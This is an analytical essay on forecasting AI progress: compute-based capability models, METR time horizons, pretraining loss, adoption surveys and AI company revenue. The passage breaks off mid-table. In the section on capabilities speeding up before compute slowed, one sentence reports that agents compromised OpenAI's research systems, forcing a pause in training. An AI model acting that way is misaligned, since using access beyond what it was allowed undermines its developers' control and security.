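Part of the progress on benchmarks comes from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, GPQA-Diamond scores among the best-value models improved only about half as fast. The same adjustment made no difference for the seven record-holders, though seven models are too few to settle the matter. On the AIME mathematics test, a model with a 10-cent budget did as well as a model with a one-dollar budget had done about three months earlier. A rise in chip prices would hurt progress most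 where better answers still depend on using much more compute.

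## Whether capabilities slow down when compute does

Costlier chips and scarcer capital would slow the growth of AI capabilities only if that growth depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that it depends almost entirely on compute. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, METR's time horizon grows half as fast. Time horizons have since grown faster than the old trend, although growth in chip sales is far below its 2023 pace.

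### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on the compute used for training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C).

Doubling the efficiency is therefore worth exactly as much as doubling the compute. The second is the Jones research equation, with experimental compute E as the only research effort:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

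Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms run ahead of experiments, new ideas become harder to find and progress slows. If they fall behind, the extra experiments speed it up. Progress settles where the two effects balance:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

While compute grows as fast as it has, this adjustment takes only months. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of compute, then

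growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. (Growth rates here are continuous, so "half as fast" means half the slope on a logarithmic chart.)

Whitfill and colleagues infer from history that γ is constant. From 2019 to 2025 compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates, which in this model is possible only if γ didn't change. They estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. With the earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, the formula gives these results:

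| Growth in compute per year | Growth in time horizon per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8× | 3.3× | 7 months |
| 2.5× | 2.25× | 10 months |
| 1.4× | 1.35× | 28 months |

The first row reproduces METR's original trend. The last row shows roughly what would follow in the earlier worked example once AI's share of the economy stopped rising.

### A test on two model families

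To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but use the same algorithms. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does.

They then fitted a single slope to 30 data points and gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²) over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

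However, the points level off at the top. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text relative to their size. The models behind METR's trend probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Correcting for this difference raises the R² to 0.949, but a curve that flattens fits better, with an R² of 0.972. The researchers don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two model families.

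A larger problem is that the test covers only half of the theory. It shows how ability changes with compute when algorithms stay the same, but not whether algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. Algorithmic progress accounts for about half of the predicted growth in time horizons, so if it continued at its old pace, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter.

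Algorithmic progress might also depend on compute because some improvements work only in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a design that saves 10% of compute in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would miss these gains. He guesses that the effect on estimates of algorithmic progress is small, because companies probably measure that progress every few months.

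An experiment with small models is at least consistent with a larger effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to about 1.9-fold a year, compared with Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold for frontier models. The 95% interval for the frontier estimate is roughly 1.9 to 37, so the two estimates may not disagree. Patel and Han think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit their small runs couldn't measure.

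### The predicted delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would do so seven years later than the old trend implies.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time went from seven months to 14, a milestone one doubling away would arrive seven months late, and one five doublings away would arrive almost three years late. Delays are also longer if returns to compute diminish. On a curve that flattens this way, the ability to do one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

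Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that a shortage of labour never holds research back, so adding AI researchers can't speed it up. They say their model stops applying if AI starts to accelerate its own development without more compute. Accounting for human researchers changes the forecast little. If the model includes OpenAI's staff growth of about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

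AI labour could grow much faster than staff numbers, and the same equations give the growth rate needed to cancel a halving of compute growth. Research labour would have to grow about 50-fold a year if compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, but only sixfold if labour has two-thirds. Whitfill and colleagues' appendix gives labour the larger weight, apparently by reversing the earlier estimate. A forecast of what happens when compute growth slows therefore depends heavily on a weight that nobody has measured by experiment.

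### Abilities sped up before compute slowed

The 2029 and 2033 dates are already outdated. In November 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon at about a work week, and the 80% horizon was about three hours in April. The table extends these figures to one-month tasks, which take about 167 working hours.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% | One-month tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months throughout | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
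| 7 months throughout | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 7 months until 2028, then 14 | Early 2028 | 2031 |

Even if time horizons immediately went back to growing at their old pace, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability before a slowdown in 2028 could have much effect. The slowdown would still delay the harder milestone by more than a year.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the recent growth in time horizons compute can explain. The world's installed compute tripled in 2025, which alone would make time horizons grow 2.6-fold a year. OpenAI's compute quadrupled as its share rose, which raises the predicted growth to 3.4-fold. But time horizons now grow tenfold a year. On a log scale, growth in the world's compute explains 42% of that, OpenAI's larger share explains 11%, and 47% is unexplained. Labs' growing share of compute therefore helps explain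 why capabilities growth didn't slow with the chip market, but not why it sped up.

This contradicts the assumption that time horizons and compute always grow in the same proportion. Compute would have had to grow more than 13-fold a year to explain tenfold growth. But it doesn't contradict the prediction that a compute shortage would slow progress, because the leading labs haven't had a long shortage.

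In the summer of 2026, OpenAI briefly had less compute for some of its work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models after agents had compromised its research systems. Further restrictions in August cut the chips used for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. The shortage was far too brief to show what a lasting one would do.

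### Reasoning training as a one-time gain

Reasoning models are the best-supported explanation for most of the remaining growth. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, often on problems a computer can check.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had started improving faster. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date, to the early part of the record for each of four capability measures. It then compared how well each curve predicted the next six months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the most accurate forecasts. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well,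 so the exact pace is uncertain.

The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the result suggests the speed-up may not be general, since the other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

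Training a model to reason can add a lot to its capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall capability, and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Models without reasoning gained six points a year on the index, and at that rate a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

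Part of this gain may not be repeatable. A comment on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning sped up progress because its compute was rapidly catching up with that of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. This is another case of share headroom. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 25-fold a year, while the total grows fivefold. Its share reaches 5% after one year, 25% after two, and 100% during the third. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total.

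If that happened soon, the commenter expected the whole boost to add less than a year of ordinary progress. It has already added nearly two years, because two years of doubling every 3.6 months makes time horizons about nine times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than the commenter thought, or something else is now driving the faster growth.

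### How much AI research adds

AI's own research labour might keep capabilities improving when compute growth slows. METR attributed most of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to this labour. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody credits AI agents for the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. The frontier isn't moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it should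 be if AI agents' research had produced a second doubling on top of the first.

This is a strong objection to inferring AI's influence directly from the chart. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation holds only if the method took a long time to reach its full effect after Anthropic first used it.

A larger training run could also account for some of the speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's data and found a good fit with a sudden jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that Mythos represented six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index, most likely because of a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost customers about five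 times as much as the previous model, which suggests that it was much larger.

Todd also doubted that AI had made researchers productive enough to explain the jump. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times, which he thought would speed up overall progress about 1.2-fold. The earlier formula for research effort gives the same answer. It puts one-third of the weight on labour, so multiplying labour by 1.6 multiplies effort by the cube root of 1.6, or about 1.2.

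If half of all progress comes from larger training runs, doubling the overall pace would require algorithmic progress to become three times as fast, which takes 27 times the labour under that formula. So if METR's conclusion is right, either AI has added far more labour than the surveys suggest, or research depends less on compute than the formula assumes.

Davidson takes the second view. He thinks a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back, though compute could still become a constraint later. He adds that crediting reinforcement learning instead doesn't help sceptics, because research would then have produced more progress for a given effort than expected. This argument is weaker than his first, since one very productive discovery doesn't show that the next will be equally productive.

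OpenAI's internal data show that agents add a lot of labour, but unevenly across tasks. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth a person's, total labour would have roughly quadrupled, and research effort would have risen about 1.6-fold. An agent's day is probably worth less on many tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did hardly any high-level planning.

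OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. The tasks that agents can't do limit overall progress, so gains on individual tasks overstate how much overall progress speeds up.

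METR tested agents on a research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour. It then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money. METR spent over $10,000 on the agents, whose horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

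GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found only random variation in training times, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, which METR called modest. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. This is consistent with compute limiting AI researchers, but METR's setup probably ran more experiments than necessary. The test also left out people working with AI, which is how the labs do most of their research.

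### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a measure that reasoning training doesn't affect. It shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures and argued that companies should use them to compare models. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.)

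*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Research done by AI could be part of the cause, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary one. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply the human research accumulated in that time and a large stock of unused computing capacity within a few months.

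On that account, the old slope was unusually low and the new one unusually high. The average since 2022, about 0.045 a year, would be a better guide to the future than either slope. Loss would also have behaved much as we would expect from Whitfill and colleagues' theory, stalling when OpenAI failed to scale pretraining and falling once it succeeded.

But models' abilities kept improving during the stall. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. This is the best evidence that researchers can find another way to improve models when one stops working. It is weaker evidence that they could keep improving them through a general compute shortage, because OpenAI still had more chips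 every year to spend on reinforcement learning and experiments.

The opposite puzzle appeared in 2026, when loss started falling much faster but broader measures of ability showed no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. If gains from longer reasoning slowed just as pretraining improved, for example, these two large changes could have offset each other and left the trend in overall ability steady.

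Loss is an imperfect measure too. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and warned that loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that the sample of test text was small, and that OpenAI changed how its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison.

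### How tests and scales change a trend

Whether abilities seem to speed up or slow down depends on how researchers measure them. Benchmark scores can't go below zero or above 100%, so progress can appear to change pace even when ability rises steadily. For example, if ability rises in equal steps that each multiply a model's odds of answering a question correctly by about seven, its score rises most per step near 50% and less near either limit.

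| Ability | Score | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | |
| −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points |

Judged by the score alone, progress would appear to speed up and then nearly stop. Epoch AI's index largely avoids this distortion by using many tests and converting scores back to an ability scale. But the statistical model defines what counts as an equal step on that scale, so equal steps needn't be equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

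Evidence of gradual acceleration depends on the choice of scale, because changing the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. Sudden breaks are more reliable evidence. If the pace of progress doubles at some point on one scale, it also doubles at that point on any smooth rescaling. The 2024 break is therefore hard to attribute to the scale alone. It could still be misleading if models had just moved on to a group of tasks that developers were training them for. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon would probably both show such a break, since both rely heavily on coding.

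Estimates of growth also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised estimated growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold a year without any change in the models. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, its time horizon is longer than the set can measure, and a few failures can change the estimate a lot.

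The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues write in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Models did badly on some tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

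Automatic grading also makes models look more capable than they are in practice. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% reliability estimated from benchmark scores with the length of task that agents complete inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

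A constant gap of that size wouldn't affect the growth rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers gave agents harder work. If the difference persists, the benchmark trend will overstate how quickly AI can take over research.

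These problems will get worse by the time anyone can test Whitfill and colleagues' main prediction. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, they will reach about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, in November 2028. If compute slowed down that year, it would do so when nobody could afford to time skilled people on the longest tasks, as METR does now.

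## Whether adoption and revenue level off

AI companies earn money from better models only if people use them and pay for them. Their revenue is the product of three things:

revenue = number of customers × use per customer × price per unit of use.

No more than 100% of firms or people can use AI, but revenue can keep growing after adoption levels off because use per customer may have no limit. One firm, for example, can run thousands of AI agents at once. The price of a given ability has been falling, which reduces revenue unless use grows faster, so revenue can also level off while use is still growing.

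### The share of firms and people using AI

Researchers usually describe diffusion, the spread of a new technology, with the logistic curve. People tend to take up a technology after seeing others use it. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few non-users are left. Multiplying the logistic growth rate given earlier by x, the share of firms using AI, gives the yearly gain:

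dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/K).

The table assumes a ceiling of 100% and r = 0.5 a year, which is close to the rate in recent American data.

| Share of firms using AI | Percentage points gained per year | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 45% |
| 25% | 9.4 | 38% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 25% |
| 75% | 9.4 | 13% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 5% |

If AI adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its growth rate falls from the start, but the number of percentage points gained each year rises until half of all firms use AI. Two people can therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether adoption is slowing. The odds, meaning users divided by non-users, are a better test because on this curve they grow by the same factor every year (1.65 for r = 0.5).

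The longest official series on AI adoption comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18% without any change in firms' behaviour. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) shows that adoption under the new question rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026.

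The growth rate of AI adoption has fallen. The share of American firms using AI rose 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and has since risen at about 49% a year. But the yearly gain has roughly doubled, from four percentage points to eight, and the odds that a firm uses AI have grown about 1.7-fold a year on both versions of the survey question. This pattern matches the early part of a logistic curve. If it continued, half of American firms would use AI around the end of 2028, and 90% in 2033.

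An earlier slowdown reported from the same survey did not last. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, revisits a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo that appeared to show large companies using AI less. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using it. That figure comes from the broader question, but the share has also risen steadily since the question changed.

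Firms' own plans have been a better guide to adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it (Federal Reserve, 2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts planned use at 20–23% between December and May, slightly below the 24.6% reached in the autumn.

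Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. The Census survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the winter figure from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census data with payments recorded by Ramp, a corporate card company, and with a McKinsey survey in which 36% of respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

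| What the survey counts | Latest share | Most it can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function | 24.6% | 4.1× |
| The same, weighted by employees (winter 2025–26) | 32% | 3.1× |
| Americans using generative AI for work (November 2025) | 41% | 2.4× |
| US businesses paying for AI through Ramp | 55.9% | 1.8× |
| Firms in the four-country executive survey | 69% | 1.4× |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | Nearly 90% | 1.1× |

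The third row comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a repeated academic survey of American adults. Allen reports that the share it measures grew fastest in the most recent quarter, so it shows no slowing either. McKinsey's measure can hardly rise any further, whatever happens to AI. None of these shares can grow tenfold, so if revenue does, most of the growth has to come from customers who use more or pay more.

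### How much each customer uses

Many firms that have adopted AI still use it very little. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Use could even exceed 40 hours a week, because agents can work unattended.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that heavier use by existing customers has driven most of its recent growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers as a group were paying about nine times as much as a year before. Quarterly revenue rose 12.3-fold over the year. If the two figures cover the same customers and period, customers who were already paying a year earlier supplied about three-quarters of the revenue (9 / 12.3).

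Growth in use per customer is harder to forecast than adoption because nobody knows its ceiling. It can also reverse more easily. A firm that has started using AI rarely stops, but it can halve its bill in a month by running fewer agents or switching to a cheaper model.

### Revenue to August 2026

The most useful data series for AI companies' revenue combines OpenAI and Anthropic, because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) put the combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and its pace in 2026 was equivalent to 7.5-fold a year. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely even double it in a year.

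You and Bye then ask how long such growth could last. Tripling every year is roughly a tenfold increase every two years, so $100 billion would become $1 trillion after two years, $10 trillion after four and $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, after six. At 7.5-fold a year, reaching $100 trillion would take only three and a half years. They conclude that within six years, either the growth has to slow or AI has to reshape the whole economy, though they don't offer the calculation as a forecast.

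Which of these happens depends partly on whether revenue comes from progress or from diffusion. Diffusion, in which more people find uses for existing models, would keep raising revenue for a while even if models stopped improving, but it fades after a few years. Progress creates new uses, and each can have its own diffusion curve, so growth of this kind can be described as a series of stacked S-curves (You and Bye). OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Around the end of 2025, coding agents became good enough to start another surge.

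A surge is little help in predicting what comes next. Suppose three uses for AI emerge, with markets that are eventually worth 10, 100 and 1,000. Each market follows a logistic curve, growing about 20-fold a year at first, and they reach half their final size in years 2, 4 and 6 respectively.

| Year | Total revenue | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | |
| 3 | 14 | 2.7× |
| 4 | 62 | 4.3× |
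| 5 | 153 | 2.4× |
| 6 | 610 | 4.0× |
| 7 | 1,063 | 1.7× |
| 8 | 1,108 | 1.04× |

Revenue quadruples in year 6. By year 8 it has almost stopped growing, because there is no fourth use. But a forecaster who assumed in year 5 that the slowdown was the end of growth would have missed a sevenfold increase. To forecast revenue beyond a year or two, we need to know what the next models will be able to do and who will pay for it.

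### Slower growth since the summer

Revenue growth has slowed since You and Bye wrote. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion on 31 October. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below the company's internal expectations. The two companies' combined run rate at the end of October was therefore about $131 billion.

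| Period | Combined run rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 7.4 months |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 5.4 months |
| January–March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 3.4 months |
| April–July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 4.3 months |
| August–October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 9 months |

Revenue has recently been growing about 2.4-fold a year, more slowly than in 2024. At that pace, it would still pass $300 billion by the end of 2027.

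Anthropic's quarterly accounts are a useful check on its run rate. Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month raises the figure a lot. It reported revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The run rate rose 14% in October, the same pace as in the third quarter, so growth seems to have settled at a lower rate. In its filing, Anthropic warns that growth could still slow sharply.

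OpenAI's figures are less reliable. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's run-rate figure came down from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. With the higher figure, combined revenue would have doubled every six months or so instead of every nine. For sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

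A stall at one company doesn't necessarily mean the market is full. Forlini attributes OpenAI's stall partly to a poorly received model and notes that Google has been gaining customers. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that existing customers have not raised their spending, which is more worrying because the trend has relied on each customer spending more. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on unpopular models and perhaps a seasonal dip, and expects growth to pick up again.

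A shortage of compute may also have contributed to the slowdown. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute rented at short notice, which cost it much more than compute under long contracts. A company with too few customers wouldn't normally do that. The slowdown is real, but one quarter is too short to show whether demand, competition or a shortage of compute caused it.

### Dating advanced AI from revenue

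Some forecasters have used revenue to predict when AI will reach a particular level of ability. The AI forecaster Thomas Larsen made one such prediction from only two assumptions. The first was that Anthropic's revenue, which had grown tenfold a year for three years to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, would keep growing at that rate. The second was that the leading company's revenue would be between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AI became so useful to AI research that removing it would slow the research more than removing the people. Together, these assumptions imply that such AI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Larsen doubted that the revenue trend would hold but couldn't say when it would break.

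The trend has held up very well in 2026. If Anthropic's run rate keeps rising 14% a month, or about 4.7-fold a year, it will be about $105 billion at the end of December. But most of the year's growth came in the first half. The table starts from $100 billion at the end of 2026.

| Growth per year | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 4.7× | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
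| 3× | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 2× | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

Slower growth pushes back the last possible date and widens the range of possible dates. A hundredfold range of revenue covers two years if revenue grows tenfold a year, but more than six if it only doubles each year. With growth that slow, the method gives little information about timing.

Critics also called the argument circular. A company could earn $10 trillion within three years only if its AI could already do most kinds of work, so anyone who doubts that such AI is near should also doubt the revenue forecast. This objection is fair at the upper end of the range but weaker at the lower end, where measured revenue shows that customers find the models far more useful than they did a year ago. Revenue is also only loosely tied to ability, since AI only slightly better than today's might earn trillions after spreading through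 the economy for a decade.

### Revenue per unit of compute

A more specific reply to Larsen was that revenue can't outgrow compute for long unless each unit of compute earns more:

growth in revenue = growth in compute × growth in revenue per unit of compute.

If revenue grows tenfold a year and compute only fourfold, revenue per unit of compute has to grow 2.5-fold a year. If compute grows threefold, revenue per unit has to grow 3.3-fold.

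Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. At the end of 2025 the company had a run rate of $9 billion and used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, so each earned about $7,600 a year. If its compute has since grown fourfold a year, as its spending on compute has, each earned about $21,000 by the end of October 2026. One more year of tenfold revenue growth would take that to about $54,000, and two more years to $134,000, which is more than most workers earn. (The estimate of compute could be wrong by 30–45% either way, which would affect the dollar amounts more than the growth.)

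Part of the increase may have come from moving chips from research to serving customers. That works only until all the chips are serving customers, and it leaves fewer for developing the next model. A company can also charge more for the same chip time, but competition limits how much more. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, according to The Straits Times.

More efficient software doesn't necessarily help either. If a chip can answer five times as many questions and competition cuts the price of an answer to a fifth, the chip earns the same as before. It earns more only if customers will pay more in total for an hour of its time because they value the extra or better answers. That can happen when models start doing work that used to need an expensive specialist, which probably explains much of the rise in 2026. So the reply doesn't rule out another year of tenfold growth. But if growth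 in compute slows to the pace set by economic growth and improving price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year in the earlier worked example, earnings per chip would have to more than double every year for revenue even to triple.

### When people use more and spend less

What falling prices do to revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%. With a constant elasticity ε,

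use = c × price^(−ε)

and since spending is price times use,

spending = c × price^(1−ε).

The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in price.

| Elasticity of demand | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | No change |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

As a technology gets cheaper, its share of spending grows if the elasticity is above one. The share shrinks if the elasticity is below one, and this can happen even while the technology spreads everywhere.

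As computers got cheaper, spending on them first rose and then fell as a share of GDP. Their price for a given level of performance fell throughout the 1990s, and American businesses responded by spending a growing share of GDP on them, roughly 1% by 2000. Prices kept falling afterwards and computers kept spreading, but businesses didn't need enough extra computers to make up for the lower prices, and by the mid-2010s the share was only about half as large. If prices fell 10% a year over those 15 years, and demand otherwise grew in line with the economy, the elasticity was about 0.56. The end of the dot-com boom and the move to rented cloud computing account for some of the fall in spending, so the true elasticity may have been higher.

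Spending on AI is rising as its price falls, as happened with computers in the 1990s. Each year, the price of achieving a given score on a science test has fallen about fivefold while revenue has more than tripled, so use must have grown at least 15-fold. If lower prices explained all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.7. That estimate is too high because better models and new customers also raised demand, independently of price.

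One company's price cuts also can't be used to measure the elasticity of demand across the whole market, because they attract customers from its rivals. Better evidence would come from tasks that AI already does well and for which most potential customers already use it. If spending on AI for those tasks is falling as it gets cheaper, total revenue can keep growing only as long as customers keep adopting AI for new tasks.

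### Whether more use becomes more output

In the long run, customers will pay for AI only what its output is worth to them. Programming is the best place to look for that output because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their work changed. Matching across years keeps developers with undetected AI use out of the comparison group.

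Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the gains were smaller at each step from commits towards a finished product.

| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
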